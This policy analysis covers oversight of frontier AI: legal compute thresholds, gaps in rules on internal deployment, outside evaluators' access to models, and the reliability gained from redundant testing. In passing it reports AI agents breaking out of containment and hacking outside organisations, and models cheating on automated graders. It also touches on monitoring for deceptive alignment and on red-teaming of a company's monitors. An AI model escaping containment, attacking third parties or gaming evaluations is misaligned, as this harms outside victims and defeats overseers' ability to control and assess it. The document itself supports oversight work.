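Designers should also check how each law counts later training. Because the state definitions include the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a model that took 6×10^25 operations to train becomes a frontier model once its developer has added more than 4×10^25. Recital 111 of the EU Act also counts fine-tuning before deployment. It includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data too, which the Illinois definition doesn't mention. A small model trained on text from a large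 one could therefore have a higher total under EU law than under Illinois law.

The rules are less settled for companies that modify another company's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Illinois text has no such figure and doesn't make clear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute from the original training run.

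### Internal use

A company's staff often use a different version of a model than its customers do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model edit experimental code or start training runs. Testing the public version reveals little about what such a system could do. Kwon and Casper reviewed the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps.

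The first concerns scope. The EU Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. Nobody has yet tested where that exemption ends, so an AI that writes most of a company's research code might fall on either side. California and New York explicitly mention internal use, but some of their duties apply when a company uses a model "extensively" internally, and neither state defines the word. The federal bill would be enforced only once a company released a system to outsiders.

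The second gap Kwon and Casper identify comes from rules written for finished products. A company can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to new tools without a release to trigger a new assessment. The state laws require quarterly summaries but don't define which changes require an update sooner. EU rules require a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides what is material.

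The third is a lack of information. Users, journalists and competitors notice problems in a public model, but regulators can't find out independently which internal models exist. California receives summaries of a company's risk assessments without the underlying data. The federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

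Their evidence is a close reading of legal texts, so it shows where a company could avoid scrutiny, not that any company has. The Illinois text also leaves a gap by calling for a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although its framework must still describe how it assesses such risk. The Illinois audit should expose a company that ignores its framework, but not before 2028.

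Several proposals would narrow these gaps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This would settle whether the rules cover those two stages, but it would do less about a model that changes after its first day of use, unless the company had to repeat the assessment.

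In November 2026 a panel of experts appointed by California's governor went further and proposed independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel would also make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials could use that figure to spot heavy internal use even if they didn't know which models were involved. None of this is law, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the legislature returns on December 7.

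### Risks outside the legal definitions

The state laws measure catastrophic harm one incident at a time, so harm that accumulates across incidents can fall outside them. If fraudsters used a model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but no theft would come near the laws' $1 billion threshold if each counted as a separate incident. The Illinois text also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

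The EU Code covers manipulation and also requires companies to report smaller harms. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a person's death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The difference from the California and Illinois definitions is clearest when someone steals a copy of a model's weights. A signatory to the Code must tell the AI Office within five days. Under the two state definitions, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months.

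A cyberattack in 2026 exposed the gap in the state rules. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish says the law's compute threshold excluded the incident. Lowering that threshold might not have been enough, because the law also defines incidents narrowly. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. A legislature would have to change both the threshold and the definition to close this gap. California's panel has recommended wider incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days.

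Some risks are barely covered anywhere. A 2026 comparison scored 21 governance instruments, including laws, international declarations and companies' own safety policies, against 29 subcategories of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument didn't address the risk, 1 that it mentioned it, 2 that it had specific provisions, and 3 that it had provisions backed by enforcement. The average over all 609 combinations was 0.64. When the comparison grouped the subcategories into eight domains, 58% of the pairs of instrument and domain had no coverage and only 2% had provisions with enforcement. Economic risks scored lowest, at 0.30, and risks of misalignment and loss of control scored highest, at 1.04.

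The average score doesn't show whether any instrument requires action on a risk. If one strong law covered a risk with a score of 3 and the other 20 instruments ignored it, the average would be only 0.14, even though the risk had enforceable coverage. The average would be higher, at 1.0, if all 21 instruments merely mentioned the risk and nobody had to do anything about it. It is more useful to know that 11 subcategories had almost no coverage in any instrument. These include monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, and coordination between countries in a crisis.

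The comparison is also limited to instruments chosen for their prominence, and it scores their texts, so it can't show whether anyone carried out the checks. A score of 3 means that an enforcement mechanism exists, and a badly drafted provision can get the same score as a good one. No company policy gets a 3 because the comparison treats them as voluntary, although California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the comparison includes the published excerpts and reasoning behind each score, so critics can correct individual scores.

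### Exemptions

The EU Code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the signatory has already assessed. This is reasonable for minor updates, since fully testing each one would waste scarce outside experts' time. But the signatory makes the comparison itself, probably with cheaper tests than an outside evaluator would use.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose a company treats a 3% improvement on a dangerous task as negligible and compares each version only with the one before. After ten 3% improvements, the model performs 34% better than the version that outside evaluators tested. A rule could prevent this by requiring the company to compare each new version with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

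The Code also exempts a company that has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none, but the company is expected to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are most likely to be scarce in specialised fields like biological weapons, where an outside check would be especially valuable. A company might also fail to find anyone because it offered too little time or insisted on strict control over publication. The Commission could require a company to publish the terms it offered and tell the AI Office as soon as its search fails. If the conditions of Article 92 were met, the office could then appoint its own experts.

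Illinois law has a less obvious exemption, under which giving a third party access to a model mainly to research, develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Without this clause, a developer would have to publish its transparency report before sending a model to testers. But the clause doesn't limit how long the access lasts or how many people get it, so a company could describe a long preview for hundreds of partners as research and publish its report months later. A cap on the number of users or the length of the preview would prevent this.

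### Start dates and model updates

A map of what each regime covers is accurate only for the date on it. During 2027, large developers in Illinois will have to publish summaries of the assessments they made under their frameworks, but Illinois won't require a framework until January 2028. California's law fills this gap for any developer it also covers, which for now is probably all of them. The gap would open if California repealed its law or a court struck it down.

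Fast-growing companies benefit from another delay, because the states' $500 million test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 has only the lighter duties until January 2028, however capable its model is. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting revenue over the most recent four quarters.

Models also change after release. Under the Illinois text, a developer must produce a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides when a change is substantial. The change can be large even if the underlying model stays much the same. Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 reports them, show almost no difference in pretraining loss between Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

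The Code deals with this partly by asking signatories to run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, but each company chooses its own points. A regulator could set some of them, for example by requiring a new assessment whenever a developer has increased the model's training compute by 10%, a benchmark score rises by a fixed amount, or the model gains access to a new kind of tool. The first trigger is easy to audit but misses improvements that take little compute, so it shouldn't be the only one.

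### Four hypothetical models

Suppose a Californian company with revenue of $5 billion has signed the EU Code, sells its models in Europe and has a testing agreement with CAISI, the US federal testing centre. It has released a closed model that took 3×10^26 operations to train and a cheaper one that took 6×10^25. Its staff also use a third model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, which the company doesn't intend to release. A Chinese company that hasn't signed the Code has published the weights of a model trained with 5×10^25 operations and offers it to European customers.

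The table covers one risk, biological weapons, and one object of scrutiny, the model's capabilities, as of December 2026. "Required" includes what signatories must do under the Code and what California requires a company to do under its own framework.

| Stage | Closed US model, 3×10^26 | Same company's model, 6×10^25 | Chinese open-weight model, 5×10^25 | Internal model, 2×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
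| Training | Required (Code, California); developer | Required (Code); developer | Absent in practice | Required (California); developer |
| Internal use | Required (Code, California); developer | Required (Code); developer | Absent in practice | Required (California); developer. EU position unclear |
| Release | Required (Code); developer and outsider. Voluntary; CAISI | Required (Code); developer, and outsider unless exempt. Voluntary; CAISI | Required (EU Act); developer. Voluntary; anyone with the weights | Does not arise |
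| Later modification | Required if the change is large enough; developer, sometimes outsider | Required (Code) if the change is large enough; developer, sometimes outsider | Required (EU Act) for the company's own updates; absent for most other modifiers | Required (California), in periodic summaries; developer |

The 3×10^26 model has the fullest coverage, but most of it comes at release. No rule requires an outside evaluator during training or internal use. California's panel proposed independent testing at every stage, which would change that. If the map is redrawn for large-scale manipulation, the Code's marks remain but the California marks disappear. Adding manipulation to the state's definition of catastrophic risk would restore the California marks.

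Every required mark for the same company's 6×10^25 model depends on the EU. If the company kept this model out of Europe, only its voluntary agreement with CAISI would remain. Even in Europe, the company could skip the outside evaluation by arguing that the model is similarly safe to its larger one. A state threshold of 10^25 for large developers would bring the model under the company's framework, but no state requires outside testing, so the legislature would need to add that requirement too.

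Lowering the threshold would help less with the Chinese model. New York or California might claim jurisdiction over the company but would struggle to collect a fine from it because it has no American office. Once the weights are public, anyone can also fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for a new model only after using about 1.7×10^25 operations, far more than removing safeguards takes.

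One advantage of published weights for oversight is that testers need nobody's permission. The most practical change would therefore be to fund and require a public institute such as CAISI to test every highly capable open-weight model soon after release, including a version with its safeguards removed. The results would come too late to stop the release, but governments and companies would learn what to defend against. Lawmakers could also require large cloud companies to see the results of such a test before hosting the model for customers.

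California's rules cover the internal model only because it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the state has to rely on the company's own summaries. The remedy is to require an outside assessment before staff begin to use a model widely, and again when its capabilities or permissions grow, and to keep a confidential register of internal models so that officials know what to ask about. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, the company could avoid both requirements by training its next internal model with 9×10^25 operations.

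## How to check whether testers can get the access they need

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations, and the UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's remit had not changed, and it still had the staff and methods to test this kind of model. A coverage map based only on remits would therefore show a voluntary outside check for Mythos 5.1 that the institute could not carry out.

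Access can also be partial. A report by an evaluator who had the public version of a model for three days may look much like one by an evaluator who had an unrestricted version for six weeks. Anyone judging a regime has to find out which version the tester had and for how long.

### The access checklist

The best check is to ask the tester these questions about the last model it examined and compare the answers with the written agreement, because a general promise of "deep access" can mean almost anything.

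1. How long did the tester have before release? METR had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Haste tends to make a model look less capable than it is.
2. Which version did the tester get? OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, meaning copies saved during training, since GPT-4, as OpenAI explained in November 2025. An early checkpoint can be weaker than the released model, so the tester should record which copy it used and ask what changed afterwards.
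3. Were the safeguards on or off? If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, the refusal doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure capability, and the version that customers will get to measure how well the safeguards hold.
4. Could the tester read the model's raw reasoning? This is the text that a model generates while working on a problem, and it can show that the model recognised a test or planned to cheat.
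5. Which internal documents did the tester see? To review part of an Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.
6. Could the tester choose which staff to interview, speak to them in private and publish what they said?
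7. Could the tester work on the company's premises? Some material, such as training code, is too sensitive to send out. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses, and METR reports that this turned up several new vulnerabilities.
8. Who could block, cut or delay the tester's report, and could the tester tell readers about it?

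METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) does well on most of the technical questions. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the raw reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this, though readers still can't tell what the post would have said without the review.

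Three outside researchers who investigated a security incident the same summer had the opposite problem, with access to the records but too little time to read them. They were looking into how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, and they had only six days on site, in three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, because they had so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

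Which questions matter most depends on the tester's remit. A test of what a model can do relies mainly on the first four, while an audit of a company's practice relies more on documents and interviews. A confidential government tester can do without the right to publish if it can brief officials who can act. For each missing item, the analyst should identify the conclusion that testers can't draw without it. For example, testers without a safeguards-off version can't conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so the map should show only a test of its safeguards.

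### The dispute over Mythos and who tests first

When Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, it limited access to about 40 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google. It feared that hackers would exploit the model's skill at finding software flaws, and wanted the partners to find and fix flaws first. According to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, the UK institute also got access, but the EU did not.

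By May 11, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access concretely, while OpenAI had offered access to its new model unprompted, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. Later that month, Anthropic proposed letting ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic also told the Commission it needed the US government's permission.

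The US export control directive of June 12 barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using Mythos and Fable. The government later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still didn't know whether they could use Mythos. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was also dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

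ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's proposal. It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But Mythos 5.1 had come out nine days before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, and ENISA could not get that version, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

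The EU's legal powers seem to have played little part in ENISA's access, which it negotiated. The AI Office, a separate body, could not enforce a demand for access until August. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that only American organisations can use.

The AI Office has since begun to use its powers, sending OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after their agents hacked outside organisations. It sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests cover external evaluation as well as security, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. If the Act applies and the answers fall short, the office could evaluate the models itself under Article 92.

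In Britain, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". That is a reasonable defence for capabilities, because one company's best model indicates what its rivals can soon build. But testing one company's model doesn't show how well another's safeguards work, because each company designs its own.

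On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint reports that a senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but the British government played down the request's effect and said the two countries were working closely together.

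OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the request. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for domestic and international partners as soon as possible. The companies had no legal duty to share models with the British, and refusing the White House could have harmed them.

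The reports differ on what would have ended the wait. According to some, the UK institute would get a model once US agencies had tested it, which would still allow British testing before release if the Americans finished early enough. According to others, the US first had to be satisfied that the model, or American computer systems, were secure. That could delay access indefinitely, since no large computer system is ever completely secure.

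The administration dropped the request after 17 days. The Telegraph reported the reversal on October 11, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days from its release. Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test "the latest generation of models", but he didn't confirm whether it has since received Mythos 5.1. When a reporter asked how durable the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

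### What each developer gives outside evaluators

Private evaluators negotiate their own terms. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies signed a White House accord that month, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord provides for independent evaluations but doesn't specify how to conduct them, as РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes, so each company can still set different terms for each evaluator.

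Anthropic has given testers the most access. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

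Other evaluators get less access from Anthropic than METR does. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need approval. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

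OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. The assessors can see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and unreleased models, but each has a particular assignment. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length and argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves individual team members and chooses which of its staff they may speak to.

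| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Can the company block publication? | Redactions and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | No | Narrow, predefined categories; METR may dispute them in public |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Yes | Publication needs approval |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice; four months | Not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence; statements by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
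| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over full reports | Confidential information; METR may disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Yes, for results on internal-only models | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not stated | Work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
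| Google and Meta: METR | Internal models and practices, early 2026 | No | Companies approved the release of non-public information |
| xAI | No embedded evaluator announced; CAISI tests its models | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek | No embedded evaluator announced; anyone can test its published models | No, for published models | No access to internal models or records |

Under Apollo's terms, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something that an employee told the assessors, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then at least know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. But an employee's warning might never reach the public if Apollo can't verify it independently.

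Anthropic's arrangement is better for auditing a company, because METR can follow a problem from a model's behaviour to staff decisions about it. OpenAI has a wider range of outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July, partly for that reason, although Anthropic had the highest grade overall. Both companies made their agreements on embedded evaluators after that ranking.

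Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have announced a team like METR's at Anthropic, but both have given outsiders substantial access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, shared their most capable internal models with raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR's thread in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company has a release coming, so it can cover internal use, which many other checks miss.

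xAI did not take part in that exercise. It has a testing agreement with CAISI and signed the White House accord, and its owner, Elon Musk, backed Amodei's proposal. No Chinese company is on the list of past partners that METR publishes. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so testers can choose the version, remove the safeguards and take as long as they like, but only after release. They learn nothing that way about the models that DeepSeek's staff use. The security assessments that China requires may tell Chinese regulators more, but foreign regimes can't count on seeing the results.

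### Reasons for restricting access

The companies' main worry is that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights for evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. By October 8, Anthropic had softened its position in some of the talks.

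Companies have reason to worry about secrets, because an evaluator that works for several of them could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Working on site with the company's laptops makes copying harder. Anthropic also requires METR's embedded team to keep its work from METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic still withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work elsewhere, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter.

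Secure premises are less useful for settling disputes over publication. The facts a company considers most valuable, such as how quickly AI is speeding up its research, can be the ones that matter most for judging risk. Anthropic, for example, heavily redacted METR's October assessment of that question. One remedy is to give the full report to a government body that can keep secrets. The published version would still lack detail, but someone besides the company and its evaluator could check the reasoning.

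Governments also cite security. A model that can find thousands of software flaws is dangerous if it leaks, especially a version without safeguards. It is sensible to give defenders time to repair systems before wider access. But the UK has systems to repair too, and Narayan said two government pilots using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. If the US needs early access for defence, the same argument supports early access for its allies. A fixed head start of, say, ten days would serve the American purpose better than an open-ended wait, provided the UK institute still had enough time before release.

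Concerns about national advantage are harder to accommodate. Mint's June article reports that the US opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general because it wanted to keep its lead in AI. A secure room in California would not overcome that objection, because the US wants to limit what foreign governments learn. Tiered access might help a little if it let foreign testers measure a model's abilities without learning how the company trained it.

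*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK would need new legislation to compel companies to share their models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would probably work for ordinary commercial releases, but a company could avoid it by not selling there, and an American company can't legally obey a British order to share a model if US export law forbids it. An agreement between the British and US governments is more likely to protect access to the most sensitive models, although either side could abandon it.

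Private evaluators similarly depend on companies' consent. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access to models and protection from company retaliation. METR's proposals include private staff interviews, prompt publication and disclosure of any limits on access. Legislators could adopt these as minimum terms without deciding what evaluators should test. Companies could then no longer offer weaker terms, and evaluators would not have to risk their working relationship with a company by asking for better ones.

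### How many evaluators there are

Several regimes rely on METR. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, partners with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. A map might therefore show outside checks at five companies and support for two public bodies that involve many of the same people. If METR made a mistake or lost staff, all of those checks could suffer at once, and its conclusions at different companies may miss the same problems. Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, and now has a team at OpenAI.

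METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the nonprofit is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. To protect confidentiality, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would make the shortage worse. If each of six developers wanted a separate team of six, the evaluators would need 36 people with skills that the developers are also hiring for.

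An evaluator that depends on companies for access may also hesitate to criticise them. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but it accepts free use of their models. Some evidence suggests that METR can criticise a company without losing access. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review finding that a section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet. This one case can't show how other companies would react, or what evaluators chose not to publish.

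Hiring large consultancies would add capacity but bring other conflicts of interest. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as another embedded evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess, yet Tom's Hardware reports that it and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards. Faculty may still do good technical work, but a regime that requires independence should not count it as independent without examining Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic.

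Government institutes can add testing capacity without a commercial stake, but their budgets differ widely. The UK institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while its US equivalent, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. CAISI can also draw on classified knowledge from other agencies, so its budget is not a full measure of what the US government can do. Even so, if the White House revived its request for US agencies to test first, the UK institute could again have to wait for a much smaller team to finish.

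## How to decide which repeated tests are worth keeping

Evaluators are scarce, so repeating another regime's test takes skilled people away from risks that nobody has examined. That is a good reason to cut some repeated tests, but not all. Whether a repeat is worth keeping depends mostly on how different the second tester's method is, how bad a missed fault would be, and how much time and money the repeat takes.

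### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an emergency landing. His plane had a problem with its rudder, and the pilot used other parts of the aircraft to compensate and landed safely. Landau argued that redundancy makes airliners reliable, while the government reformers of his day treated any duplication between agencies as waste.

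Landau took the theory from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that enough unreliable components can form a reliable system. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about US military procurement, quotes Landau's conclusion that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability. Each extra component multiplies the chance of total failure by the same small fraction. The post contrasts this with a process in which every step has to work. With 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, such a process succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

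In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau also wrote that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts, and so no duplication, could not detect its own errors. He recommended pursuing competing strategies at the same time but separately, because each is an experiment and an experiment needs a control. The blog gives the example of the Pentagon, which was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch and had little way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

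When a single evaluator reports that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the model may lack the knowledge, or the evaluator may have prompted it badly. If a second team then gets the model to help, the first result was wrong. A second failure supports the first result but doesn't prove it, because both teams may have made the same mistake.

Landau's argument depends on components failing independently. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines near Jakarta because they had all taken in ash from the same volcano, and a fifth engine of the same design would have stopped too.

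### What a second tester adds

Suppose a tester misses any given fault with probability q. If a second tester has the same miss rate and the two testers' misses are independent, both miss the fault with probability q². If their misses have correlation r, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q)

This follows from scoring each tester 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance that both miss is then the average of the product of their scores. That average equals the product of their separate averages, q², plus their covariance. The covariance is r times the variance of either score, which is q(1 − q). The chance that both miss is therefore q² when r is 0 and q when r is 1, in which case the second tester adds nothing.

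The figures below are only an illustration, since nobody appears to have published values of r for frontier AI evaluators.

| Testers | Chance that a fault escapes | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| One tester who detects 60% | 0.40 | 60% |
| Plus an equally good tester, independent | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 84% |
| Plus an equally good tester, r = 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28 | 72% |
| Plus a weaker tester who detects 40%, independent | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 76% |

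The weaker, independent tester adds 16 percentage points, while the stronger tester, who works much like the first, adds 12. With these detection rates, the weaker tester is the better choice whenever the stronger one's correlation with the first is above one third.

The formula also gives the share of the first tester's misses that an equally good second tester would catch, which is (1 − q)(1 − r). Here that share is 60% if the testers are independent and 30% if r = 0.5.

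Correlation often comes from a shared blind spot. The r = 0.5 case would arise if neither tester could detect a quarter of all faults and each independently detected 80% of the rest, or 60% of the total. A third tester with the same blind spot would raise detection only from 72% to about 74%, and no number of such testers could exceed 75%. If all three testers were fully independent and each detected 60% of faults, the third would raise detection from 84% to about 94%. Landau's geometric gains require this full independence.

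Several blind spots of this kind are already known in AI testing. Evaluators usually cap how much computation a model may use on a task, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has shown that raising the cap changes the measured capability. Two institutes with the same low cap would therefore underrate the same model. UK AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a trick that fools one automatic grader may well fool another. Its free testing framework, Inspect, saves other evaluators a lot of work, but a bug in it could distort the results of everyone who uses it.

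The names of the organisations are a poor guide to whether two tests are independent. Two regimes that both rely on METR may have the same blind spots, and a single institute can run two tests with little in common. A designer should compare the tests' tasks, tools, model versions, graders and people.

A second tester also produces more false alarms. If each of two independent testers wrongly reports a dangerous fault in 5% of safe models, at least one will wrongly report a fault in almost 10% of them. A regime that keeps both testers needs a way to settle disagreements, such as having each tester try to reproduce the other's finding.

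### What repetition costs

Every extra test costs money and takes time from evaluators and from the developer's staff, who have to set up access and answer questions. It may also delay a release, depending on the schedule. Two three-week tests take three weeks if they run in parallel and six if one has to wait for the other, as the White House wanted the British institute to do in September 2026.

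Repeated tests also have to be coordinated. The law professor Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, notes critics' point that badly coordinated programmes can waste money and undermine their own objectives. He also argues that the US Congress usually creates duplicate programmes without considering whether duplication is a good idea, because its committees have overlapping jurisdictions and each wants to protect and expand its own. AI regimes have developed in a similarly uncoordinated way, so the existence of two tests is no evidence that anyone thought the second was worth having.

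Adding testers makes it more likely that one will find a fault, but also that a careless one will leak the model. If each tester has a 1% chance of causing a leak, five independent testers have a 4.9% chance of causing at least one. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of an auditing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This reduces the risk from each tester, but the total risk still rises with every tester added.

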